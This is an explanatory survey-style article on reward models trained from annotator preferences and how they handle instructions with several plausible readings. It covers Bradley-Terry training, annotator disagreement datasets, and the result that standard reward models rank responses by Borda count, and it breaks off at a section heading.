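# Reward models that represent several readings of an ambiguous instruction

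## Ambiguous instructions and the reward models trained on them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes an instruction and a response and returns a score estimating how well people would like the response. Developers of language models train reward models on the choices of annotators, who see two responses to the same instruction and pick one. The developers then use the scores to train the language model itself. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Instructions with more than one plausible reading cause problems because annotators who read them differently pick different responses, and a standard reward model has to fit all their choices with one score per response.

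### From choices to scores

People can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives as the core intuition behind preference data. In a typical interface, the annotator talks with a model, gets two candidate replies and marks a preference on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so doesn't allow ties. Before training, developers commonly discard most of this detail and keep only which response was chosen and which was rejected. Some collectors instead ask annotators to rate each response from 1 to 5, then pair a high-rated response with a lower-rated one. Teams that cannot afford annotators often use a language model's judgments.

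The label shows only that the annotator preferred one response to the other, and both may be wrong. The annotator also does not always know what the instruction was for. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who labels a pair should also have written the prompt. The concern there is flattery, but the question is also relevant to ambiguity, since anyone who labels someone else's instruction has to guess what that person wanted.

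To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two responses to one instruction, then

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The reward model is usually a language model with a different output. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common design, in which a small added component, the "head", turns the network's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. The model scores both responses in each training pair, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss −log logistic(r_chosen − r_rejected). The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it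 scores 1 lower, so pairs in the wrong order change the weights more.

The standard training method is logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, and only the differences carry meaning. Adding 10 to the score of every response to an instruction does not change any predicted choice. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) equivalently describes training as moving the model's win probabilities towards the win rates in the data. If three annotators in four choose A over B, the best-fitting score gap is ln 3, about 1.1, whether the fourth misclicked, had an unusual taste or understood the instruction differently. The formula treats all three as the same chance event. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) criticises the standard method for assuming a single reward function for all annotators when their preferences may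 vary.

A trained reward model can score far more responses than any team of annotators could read. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that also estimate their own uncertainty, names the main uses. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement-learning algorithms such as PPO and GRPO change the language model itself: it writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the model they began with, so that training maximises

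average score − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model),

where KL is a measure of how far two probability distributions differ and β sets the weight of the penalty. Any flaw in the score passes into the language model at this stage. Best-of-N sampling, for one, uses only the order of the scores, so a response that leads by 0.01 wins as surely as one that leads by 3.

### Readings, and what resembles them

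A reading is a plausible account of what the writer of an instruction wanted, and an instruction is ambiguous if it has more than one reading. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) formalize this idea in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. In their model, a response's utility depends on the intent behind the prompt, which the prompt only partly specifies. An annotator infers an intent from the prompt, then chooses between the responses with the Bradley-Terry probability for that intent. The training data contain the prompt and the choice, but not the inferred intent. Annotators often disagree (the paper cites agreement of about 65% on two-way choices), but differing intents are only one possible cause and are easy to confuse with the others.

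Some instructions contain a word with several meanings. In "Draw a bat", the bat could be an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Names can also be ambiguous. Su and Cardie (2026) give the example "Who is Ben Stone?" in *Knowing but Not Showing*, where the name could refer to any of several unrelated fictional characters.

Other instructions use words with one clear meaning but leave out something the response needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a person who orders filet mignon without saying whether it should be cooked. The order calls for a cooked steak in a restaurant and a raw one at a butcher's. Philosophers of language call this underspecification and reserve "ambiguity" for words with several meanings, such as "bat". Everyday usage calls both ambiguity, which is more practical for reward models because the annotator has to decide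 what was intended in either case.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, studied such omissions in the prompts that developers write for applications. A prompt for a trip adviser may set the tone and forbid bookings but leave open whether to remind travellers about visas. The study tested language models from 2024 and early 2025 on 60 plausible requirements. Models often met requirements that the prompt left out, doing so at least 98% of the time in 41% of cases. But after an update to a newer version of the same model, large drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. Stating every requirement did not solve the problem either, because the models' accuracy on stated requirements fell by as much as 19% as the list grew longer.

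Some evidence suggests that language models process double meanings differently from missing details. In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) trained small models from scratch on recipes and children's stories in which they had merged pairs of words. Some pairs were unrelated ("marmalade" and "structure" became "structalade"), and others belonged to the same category ("mango" and "papaya" became "papango"). Inside the trained models, context separated the two meanings of a word like "structalade", while "papango" stayed general. This is what one would expect if surrounding words can settle a double meaning but cannot supply a detail that nobody mentioned. The models had only six layers and narrow vocabularies, so the result is weak evidence at most about large reward models.

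Annotators can also agree on what an instruction asks for and still choose differently. Given "Write a limerick about a cat" and two competent limericks, they may disagree about which is funnier. A rough test is to imagine asking the instruction's writer, "Which did you mean?" The answer would settle the choice in the bat and steak examples, but the question makes little sense for the limericks. There is no sharp line between taste and interpretation. An annotator who prefers plain wording may simply like it, or may have read the instruction as a request from a beginner. Pitis and colleagues do not try to separate the two, and their "context" includes facts about the user, such as level of education, as well as the user's goals.

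Finally, the reward model's scores may be uncertain because it was trained on little relevant data. The instruction "Translate 'good morning' into Faroese" is clear, and Faroese speakers would largely agree on the answers, but the training pairs may contain hardly any Faroese. *RewardUQ* is about this kind of uncertainty. A common way to estimate it is to train several reward models from different random starting points and measure how much their scores for the same response differ.

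More labels shrink that last kind of uncertainty, but they don't shrink a split between readings, only make the estimate of it more exact. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers cannot train away the uncertainty caused by an incomplete request, because the user has left out information that no amount of knowledge can supply. A follow-up question can supply it, so they reject the usual division of uncertainty into a reducible part, due to ignorance, and an irreducible part, due to the data, because what counts as reducible depends on whether the system may ask. They also report tests of many methods that are supposed to estimate the two parts separately, in which the two estimates were highly correlated, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Most of that evidence comes from outside reward modelling, but it is a reason for caution about any reward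 model that outputs one number for "ambiguity" and another for "lack of data".

### A guide to Cambridge

In an invented example, 60% of the people who give a language model the instruction "Write a short guide to Cambridge" mean the English city, and 40% mean the one in Massachusetts. The model has produced three responses, and how good each one is depends on which city the person meant.

| Response | Worth if the writer meant England (60%) | Worth if the writer meant Massachusetts (40%) |
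|---|---|---|
| A: covers the English city | 1 | 0 |
| B: covers the American city | 0 | 1 |
| C: treats both briefly | 0.7 | 0.7 |

An annotator who thinks of England ranks the responses A, C, B, and one who thinks of Massachusetts ranks them B, C, A. Both put C second. They disagree because they read the instruction differently, not because their tastes differ, and adding more annotators would not remove the disagreement.

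A standard reward model has to place A, B and C on a single scale, and the resulting order follows a voting rule, the Borda count, that its developers probably never meant to adopt. It could be right to favour A, because it is the best response for most people, or C, because it gives nobody a guide to the wrong city. Choosing between them means deciding whom to serve, and one number per response does not include the information needed to make that decision.

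### Whether ambiguity depends on the model

In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) propose that ambiguity depends on the responding model as well as on the instruction and the people who read it. Their example is the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. They call the set of all valid answers the world answer support, and a question is world-ambiguous when that set has more than one member. Model ambiguity counts only the valid answers that a given model can produce, so the question is ambiguous for a model with information about both films but not for a model with information about only one.

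To estimate the smaller set, they ask the model several times to list every plausible answer. For each candidate, the model writes a clarified question that should have only that answer ("Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film?"), then answers it ten times. They keep the candidate if it is the most frequent answer and appears at least six times. Across the four models tested, larger ones could produce more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of the full set.

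The case for this view is practical, because a model cannot choose between readings if it can produce an answer for only one of them. Whether it should answer, ask or abstain therefore depends on the model. Tang and colleagues tested whether older methods for detecting ambiguity could tell which questions were ambiguous for a particular model. Most performed close to chance, although they had done well at judging questions in general. An earlier result also supports this view. In *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained models to ask for clarification, using questions that each model's own uncertainty marked as ambiguous. Mistral 7B trained on 1,382 such examples and correctly handled questions beat a version trained on all 10,036 human-labelled examples on all five test sets.

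The rule derived from model ambiguity can fail the person who asked. If someone means the 1967 film and the model has information only about the 2016 one, the rule is to answer "Scarlett Johansson" without comment, because the model's set contains a single answer. For that person, this is the worst outcome. The argument of Kirchhof and colleagues applies here, because the missing information is the user's and is missing regardless of what the model contains. Tang and colleagues note that their measure leaves out readings a model can recognise but not answer. For example, a model with no cast list for the older film could still mention that the film exists. The measure also does not account for how likely each reading is, so a 60–40 split and a 99–1 split count the same.

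A model may have access to several readings of a question and still not use them. Su and Cardie tested ten models, up to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the same questions, they typically answered more than 95% and asked for clarification on about 5% at most. Su and Cardie suspect that the cause is the reward signal, which favours responses that annotators rate as helpful, but their experiments did not vary it.

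Tang and colleagues tested question answering and the translation of questions into database queries, not reward models. For reward models, their distinction seems most useful for describing a limit on which readings a model can represent. The annotators' readings shape the labels regardless of what the reward model has learned. Even if the model had no information about the Massachusetts city, 40% of the people in the Cambridge example would still choose B over A, and the model would have to treat their choices as noise. It therefore makes more sense to define ambiguity by the instruction and its readers, and to ask separately which readings a given reward model can represent.

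Researchers have developed three main ways to represent the different readings. A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each response. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), for example, uses a mean and a standard deviation. Such a model would give A and B wide ranges and C a narrow one. A context-conditioned reward model, the kind that Pitis and colleagues train, takes a written statement of the reading as an extra input. It would score A high when the statement names England and low when it names Massachusetts. A third approach fits several reward functions, each to a different pattern of choices, so nobody has to write the readings down.

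## Why annotators prefer different responses to the same instruction

All three designs are worth building only if different readings cause much of the disagreement between annotators. A dataset with one label per pair, or with only the majority's choice, cannot show whether they do. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels behind two public datasets and sorted the disagreements by cause. They attributed about a fifth of them to unclear instructions and many more to differences of taste.

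### Two datasets with several labels per pair

The first dataset, MultiPref, contains 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 instructions, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning from the strength of preferences. Four people labelled each pair, two with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers. Each either declared a tie or chose a response and marked it as slightly or significantly better.

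*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), from the chip company NVIDIA, describes the second dataset. Over 95% of its instructions come from ShareGPT, a platform where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. About 1,000 annotators, all based in the United States, rated responses one at a time for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Three annotators rated each response at first, and two more were added if the first three differed by more than two points. Zhang and colleagues worked with about 12,000 pairs, including those that NVIDIA had left out of the public release. They turned the ratings into preferences by subtraction, counting a one-point gap between two responses as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

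"Diverging Preferences: When do Annotators Disagree and do Models Know?" defines a pair of responses as diverging if annotators chose opposite responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This includes 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Stronger disagreement, where each response was significantly preferred by at least one annotator, is less common in MultiPref (11% of pairs) than in HelpSteer2 (15%). MultiPref's higher total is probably due partly to its fourth annotator, who adds another chance for disagreement.

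Zhang and colleagues also report quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. It penalises each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings. Kappa is low for both datasets, at 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

The public release of HelpSteer2 shows much more agreement between annotators than the original ratings did. Kappa for the helpfulness ratings was initially 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after the team clarified the guidelines, dropped annotators who often disagreed with others, and kept only the three ratings closest to one another for each sample. Removing the samples whose ratings still differed by more than two points raised it to 0.791. In total, the team and its contractor discarded about half of all annotations.

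Wang, Dong and colleagues cleaned the data because noisy ratings can make it harder for a reward model to learn which responses deserve a high score, but they concede that some of the differences reflect subjectivity or individual preference. When an instruction is ambiguous, keeping only the three ratings closest to one another can hide a disagreement about what it means. Suppose five annotators rate response A, the guide to Cambridge in England, and three think the instruction refers to that city while two think it refers to Cambridge in Massachusetts. The three closest ratings are likely to be the three high ones, so the dataset would show agreement where the annotators had split 60–40. One of the clarified guidelines covered how to rate helpfulness when the instruction is unclear, and such a rule can make annotators agree without making it any clearer what the writer wanted.

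The split also depends on who the annotators are. 40% of writers mean Massachusetts, but annotators who are all based in the United States would presumably think of it more often than that. The split is evidence that two readings exist, but a poor estimate of how common each one is among users.

### Ten causes of disagreement

To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes in four classes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to test whether they could apply the list consistently.

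| Class | Cause | Example from the datasets | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecification | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": a self-introduction, or a command prompt waiting for input | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | Whether gold or silver makes the better gift necklace: 356 words, or 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | A comparison of Chongqing and Chengdu hot pot: a numbered list of features, or a headed section for each city | 20% | 32% |
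| Response style | Aesthetic taste | A recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky": two different nonsense poems | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | An explanation of Schrödinger's cat: with the Copenhagen interpretation, or in more general terms | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically: there are none, or here are some | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | "!! Three x 9 minus s3v3n EQ-uals ??": a statement that it has no answer, or a guess at the meaning | 4% | 4% |
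| Refusals | Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government: a refusal, or enthusiastic help | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | A question that presumes Latinos are privileged: a general remark, or a correction of the premise | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes and invented content | A question about generators in modular arithmetic: one response offers a method for finding primes | 14% | 24% |

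The clearest case of two readings is the instruction to pretend to be a server for PostgreSQL, a database program. One response is an in-character introduction from a robust and scalable server. The other shows the program's command prompt, where the user can type something. As with responses A and B in the Cambridge example, each response follows a different reading of the instruction. Someone who wants to practise database commands can use only the second response, while someone who wants role play may find it baffling.

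Annotators can disagree about a pair for several reasons at once. The shares of the causes add up to 161% for MultiPref and 162% for HelpSteer2, so the average pair has about 1.6 causes. Responses A and C in the Cambridge example would be a typical case. One annotator may prefer A because they are thinking of England or because they think C covers each city too briefly, and another may prefer C because they like short answers.

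Underspecification contributes to 20% of the 39% of MultiPref pairs that diverge, or about 8% of all pairs, and to about 5% of all pairs in HelpSteer2. These estimates may be too low, because the label covers only pairs in which both responses address distinct, valid interpretations of the task. Zhang and colleagues describe disagreements about complexity as arising when responses suit users with different backgrounds and goals. The person who asked about Schrödinger's cat didn't say how much physics they knew, and under Pitis and colleagues' broad definition of context, this is also a missing part of the instruction. If every complexity case counted as a difference in reading, such differences would contribute to at most 30% of diverging pairs in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2.

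The percentages are imprecise. In a random sample of 100 pairs, an observed share of 20% is compatible with a true share from about 13% to 29%, and in a sample of 50, from about 11% to 33%. The three labellers also agreed only moderately. Kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A measure that gives credit for overlapping sets was 0.68 and 0.62, respectively.

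The share of disagreements due to each cause also depends on the mix of instructions. Two kinds of refusal account for 20% of disagreements in MultiPref and none in HelpSteer2. MultiPref includes instructions from a collection that Anthropic built to provoke harmful answers, whereas HelpSteer2 drew mostly on ordinary conversations, and its annotators were told to flag unsafe content. A dataset of short, context-free questions might well contain far more underspecification than either.

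The style categories have a more basic problem. The labellers read two responses on which annotators had disagreed and judged what the disagreement was probably about. If one response is seven times as long as the other, verbosity is an obvious candidate, but responses to the same instruction often differ in length even when everyone prefers the same one. Zhang and colleagues labelled only diverging pairs, so the 38% and 44% for verbosity can't be compared with a rate for pairs on which annotators agreed. This is less of a problem for underspecification, since two responses seldom carry out different tasks unless the instruction allows it.

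### Whether the ratings form groups

If annotators disagree because they read an instruction differently, their ratings of a response should fall into a high group and a low group. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) looked for such groups in both datasets. In HelpSteer2, the highest and lowest helpfulness ratings were at least two points apart for 43% of responses. The ratings fell into separated clusters for 28% of responses and included both low and high scores for 24%. (This 24% counts single responses and matches the 24% of diverging pairs only by coincidence.) The figures for factual correctness were almost identical, at 42%, 28% and 24%.

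MultiPref has choices instead of ratings, so each choice was placed on a scale from −2 to 2. Annotators took opposite sides on 46% of pairs, compared with the 39% that Zhang and colleagues report, probably because the higher figure includes pairs on which every preference was slight. Separated clusters appeared in 37% of pairs and strong polarisation in 11%.

Wang, He and colleagues conclude that disagreement often has a clustered or polarised structure and is more than small fluctuations around an average. But three to five ratings per response are too few to distinguish two camps from one wide spread of opinion. A population with a single-peaked distribution of opinion and no separate groups could produce similar disagreement. If 50% of people gave a response the middle score, 20% gave each neighbouring score and 5% gave each extreme, the highest and lowest of three independent ratings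 would differ by two or more points 42% of the time. In 28% of cases, at least one rating would be below the middle and another above it. Both figures are close to those in the HelpSteer2 data, though the comparison is rough because real responses vary in quality.

How much annotators disagree depends heavily on the question, which is better evidence that the disagreement is not just carelessness. MultiPref's annotators agreed completely on 87% of pairs when they judged which response was less harmful. The same people, using the same interface, split far more often over helpfulness. However, this gap could also arise because in many pairs neither response can have been harmful, so a tie was the obvious answer.

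### Disagreement without different readings

The same person can also prefer different responses at different times. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared responses to questions they had earlier asked ChatGPT, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called a response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The questions were their own, so the changes did not come from having to guess what someone else meant.

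A simple calculation shows how much disagreement such instability could cause. Suppose each choice matches the person's settled leaning with probability q and otherwise goes the other way. Two choices by the same person then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²,

which is 0.68 when q = 0.8. If four such people all had the same leaning, the chance that at least one would choose differently from the others is 1 − 0.8⁴ − 0.2⁴, or about 59%. That exceeds the 39% of MultiPref pairs that diverge. The calculation leaves out ties, and a sample of ten people judging unusually personal material may be a bad guide to MultiPref's annotators. But it does mean that a high rate of disagreement, by itself, is no evidence of different readings or even of different tastes.

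Evidence from text classification suggests that disagreement also depends on the items being judged. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) classed texts as clear if two human coders had put them in the same category and ambiguous if they had not, then compared language models with a third coder. The models agreed with the third coder much less on the ambiguous texts. They also disagreed with one another more on those texts, and most of them changed their answers more often when the researchers altered the prompt slightly. Tired or hurried coders would not explain why the models had trouble with the same texts, and the paper attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the texts or in the coding rules. This is only limited evidence that ambiguous instructions cause differences in preference, because people and models would also disagree about two responses of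 nearly equal quality, even if the instruction had only one reading.

Annotators may also agree about the instruction but interpret the researchers' question differently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each may apply their own meaning consistently, so asking them again will not reveal the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest improving the annotation task, whereas a real difference in values might call for personalised models. This ambiguity is in the annotation guidelines, which the user may never have seen, so it should not be treated as ambiguity in the instruction.

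Comparing annotators from different backgrounds does not show whether they interpret an instruction differently or have different preferences. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, divides the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators, and warns that they interact. Different groups can interpret an ambiguous text in systematically different ways. If British annotators preferred response A in the Cambridge example and American annotators preferred B, this might look like national pride even if both groups were only guessing which city the writer meant.

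### Several acceptable answers or no preference at all

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that when annotators disagree, reducing their judgments to a single winner discards valid answers. Ghafouri and colleagues (2026) argue instead that some of these judgments don't reflect any preference.

Chua and colleagues illustrate their argument with the question of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Either year can be right, depending on which country the question is about, but a system that keeps only the most popular answer drops one of them. In their study, 20 Malaysians judged responses to 107 instructions on topics such as language, religion and workplace disputes. For each instruction, three people saw three responses, marked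 each one as acceptable or not, and gave a short reason. They could accept all three or none.

On 85 of the 107 instructions (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the three judges. Participants accepted more than one response 70% of the time. Chua and colleagues infer that forced choices may produce the apparent consensus that reward models then learn. Forced choices can also produce apparent disagreement. Two people who would accept either response may choose differently when they have to pick one, and the dataset then records their choices as a conflict.

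The finding that 79% of instructions had two or more responses with majority support is weaker evidence for several valid interpretations than it seems. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, the figure would still have been about 80%, so it mainly reflects how readily they accepted responses. Their written reasons are more informative. In one case, all three judges accepted practical advice about a village proverb, and two also accepted a response based on a different reading of the words, which explained the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult. In many other cases, participants may just have accepted two good answers based on the same reading.

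Survey researchers found in the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and give different answers when asked again. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, and found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same response to the same message at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

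The team judged 25 of the 44 cases (57%) to be non-attitudes. It called another 14 (32%) constructed preferences, which are opinions the annotator formed on the spot from whatever seemed important at the time. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points the first time and 54 the second, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. Four cases looked like inattention, and one like a real but unsettled opinion.

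These proportions don't measure how common non-attitudes are in general, because the team examined only inconsistent ratings. They also depend on the team's judgment. The team classified all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, but it had reasoned from the start that such exchanges give people no basis for a preference.

A second analysis by the team suggests that inconsistency can shift ratings in one direction rather than averaging out. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful requests are, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Excluding highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Unstable labels might therefore be mistaken for the view of a minority that actually disagrees.

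An unstable label may still reflect different readings of the instruction. One PRISM participant asked for a small story about chicken and dumplings, received advice on writing a cookbook, and rated that response 100 on one occasion and 50 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the response could seem either to helpfully anticipate the user's needs or to fail to follow the instruction. An annotator with no ties to either Cambridge could likewise think of the one in England on Monday and the one in Massachusetts on Thursday. Each choice would be a sensible response to a real ambiguity, but this annotator would fail a consistency check that someone who thinks only of England would pass. Filtering annotators by consistency, which Ghafouri and colleagues offer as one remedy for non-attitudes, could therefore remove some of the people who notice both readings.

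Each of the two papers may well be right about some labels, but their data cannot show how many. Chua and colleagues collected reasons but did not repeat any judgments, while Ghafouri and colleagues had repeated judgments but no reasons. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses. None of them asked annotators what they thought the instruction's writer wanted, which would be the most direct test. The most convincing examples of different readings are therefore pairs like the two PostgreSQL responses, which carry out different tasks.

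## How a single score merges several readings

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a standard reward model trained on the choices of annotators who read the instruction differently ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average value, as it does in the Cambridge example.

### The hidden-context model

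Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. This includes the annotator's reading of the instruction, as well as their identity, the goal they judge by, and random lapses of judgment. The definition is therefore very general, but it does not distinguish between these causes.

A response a has the value u(a, z) for an annotator whose hidden context is z. Each annotator picks the response with the higher value, or picks at random if the values are equal. The reward model receives a but never z, so all it can learn about two responses is how often people choose one over the other:

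P(a beats b) = the probability, as z varies, that u(a, z) > u(b, z), with ties counting half.

In the Cambridge example, z is the city the annotator has in mind. Suppose annotators split 60–40 between the two cities, as writers do. The majority ranks the responses A, C, B from best to worst, and the minority ranks them B, C, A. A therefore beats B, A beats C, and C beats B, each 60% of the time.

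### Ranking by Borda count

A response's Borda count is its average probability of being preferred to the responses it is compared with. Bradley-Terry training scores response A above response B exactly when A has the higher Borda count (Theorem 3.1 in the paper).

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the minimum of the training loss, no small change to any score reduces the loss further. For the Bradley-Terry loss, this requires each response's average predicted win rate to equal its average actual win rate:

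average over b of logistic(r_a − r_b) = average over b of P(a beats b).

Both averages include the comparison of a with itself, which counts as 50%. The right-hand side is the Borda count. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r_a for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

The Borda counts in the table below leave out self-comparisons, which doesn't change the order. The scores are the best fit to the three win rates, with C's score set to zero because only differences between scores matter.

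| Response | Average value | Borda count | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: English city | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| B: American city | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.27 |
| C: both, briefly | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |

Average value ranks the responses C, A, B, but the reward model ranks them A, C, B because the Borda count uses only a response's rank under each reading. A comes first for 60% of annotators and last for the rest, while C always comes second. If C were worth 0.99 or 0.01 under both readings, annotators would still make the same choices, so the reward model would learn the same scores.

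A standard reward model scores A, the guide to the English city, above the guide to both cities whenever more than half of annotators think of England. But A is worth more on average only when more than 70% do. Between those two shares, the model gives the higher score to the guide that is worth less on average.

A lead of 0.27 is small, but Halpern and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can magnify small gaps. With the KL penalty described earlier, ideal training would multiply each response's starting probability by exp(score / β) and rescale. If the language model wrote A, B and C equally often at first and β were 0.1, it would end up writing A, the guide to the English city, 93% of the time, C 6% and B less than 1%, even though the split between readings was only 60–40.

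The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. Suppose everyone who thinks of Massachusetts claimed to prefer C to B. C would then beat B every time, and its Borda count would rise to 0.7, above A's. Those annotators would get a response worth 0.7 to them instead of one worth nothing. Hired annotators guessing what a stranger meant have little reason to do this, but users who rate answers to their own questions might have more.

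### When the ranking matches average value

Each response's value is its average plus a deviation that depends on the hidden context. By Theorem 3.2, the reward model does rank responses by average value if the deviations are independent across responses and all have the same distribution. (The theorem also requires a mild technical condition, which normal and uniform distributions satisfy.) Random misjudgments fit this description well, since an annotator who overrates one limerick is no more likely to underrate the other.

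Different readings do not meet the theorem's condition. For annotators who think of England, A's value is 0.4 above its average and B's is 0.4 below. For those who think of Massachusetts, A's is 0.6 below and B's is 0.6 above. In both groups, B's deviation is the exact opposite of A's, and C has none. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the rankings can still happen to agree, as they would in the Cambridge example if 80% of annotators thought of England.

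Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. For the low-income minority, the information may determine whether they can afford college. Average value favours including it, while the Borda count favours leaving it out. The researchers do not conclude that averages are always better, because giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Developers also could not simply switch to averages, because people's choices alone do not always contain enough information to determine them.

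The Cambridge result also depends on annotators choosing without error once they have settled on a reading. Pitis and colleagues assume instead that annotators make Bradley-Terry errors, which are more common when two responses are close in value and so carry information about how large the differences are. If the values in the example are used directly as Bradley-Terry scores, C beats A 52% of the time, and the Borda counts rank C first, then A, then B, which matches the order by average value. As choices become more reliable, A takes the lead when annotators who think of England choose A over C about 86% of the time.

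It is hard to know which side of that line real annotators are on. The repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest that annotators often make errors, especially when their preference is slight, but the judgments came from only ten people. If errors were instead equally common for all pairs, every win rate would move closer to 50% and A would still rank first.

### The effect of the other responses

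Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as tending to favour compromises. It rewards responses that do reasonably well against many others, and critics complain that this gives bland answers an advantage. In the Cambridge example it works against the compromise, C, because C has only two competitors and always loses to one of them.

Suppose the comparisons also include a weaker guide to each city, worth 0.5 to people who mean that city and 0 to everyone else. C beats both weaker guides every time, so its Borda count rises to 0.75, while A's rises only to 0.65. C now has the higher score, even though nobody's opinion of A or C has changed and A still beats C 60% of the time.

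Near-duplicates can also change the result. If the comparisons include A, B, C and five versions of B that people who mean Massachusetts rank just below B and above C, B comes first with a Borda count of 0.61. A stays at 0.60, although it beats every other response 60–40. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, which tend to write the same answer in many forms. For an ambiguous instruction, the number of versions may reflect which reading the language model usually follows.

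Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that annotators compare all pairs equally often. Halpern and colleagues prove the theorem for any distribution of responses, with each opposing response weighted by how often it appears. The ranking therefore depends partly on which responses the data collector chooses to compare.

Many developers reduce the labels for each pair to a majority vote before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, the scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. A would come first in all the cases above because it wins every contest. Taking the majority vote removes the sensitivity to near-duplicates here, but only because it records each 60–40 split as if everyone had England in mind.

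Siththaranjan and colleagues checked their theorem in a small simulation. The options were numbers from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was always worth its own number, and an option from 0.8 up was equally likely to be worth twice its number or nothing. The average value therefore rose all the way to 1, but the Borda count peaked just below 0.8. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, so this time the reward model scored the safe options just below 0.8 higher than the gambles.

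They also trained language-model reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward model does not receive the criterion as input, so the criterion is a hidden context, but one the researchers know. They tested each model on prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and counted how often it scored the harmful response above a safe one. The rate was 52% for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels, 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels, and 25% for one trained on both. Merging the two criteria clearly affected the scores, but many ways of combining them would produce an intermediate rate, so this result does not test the Borda count in particular.

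### Decisive scores on divided pairs

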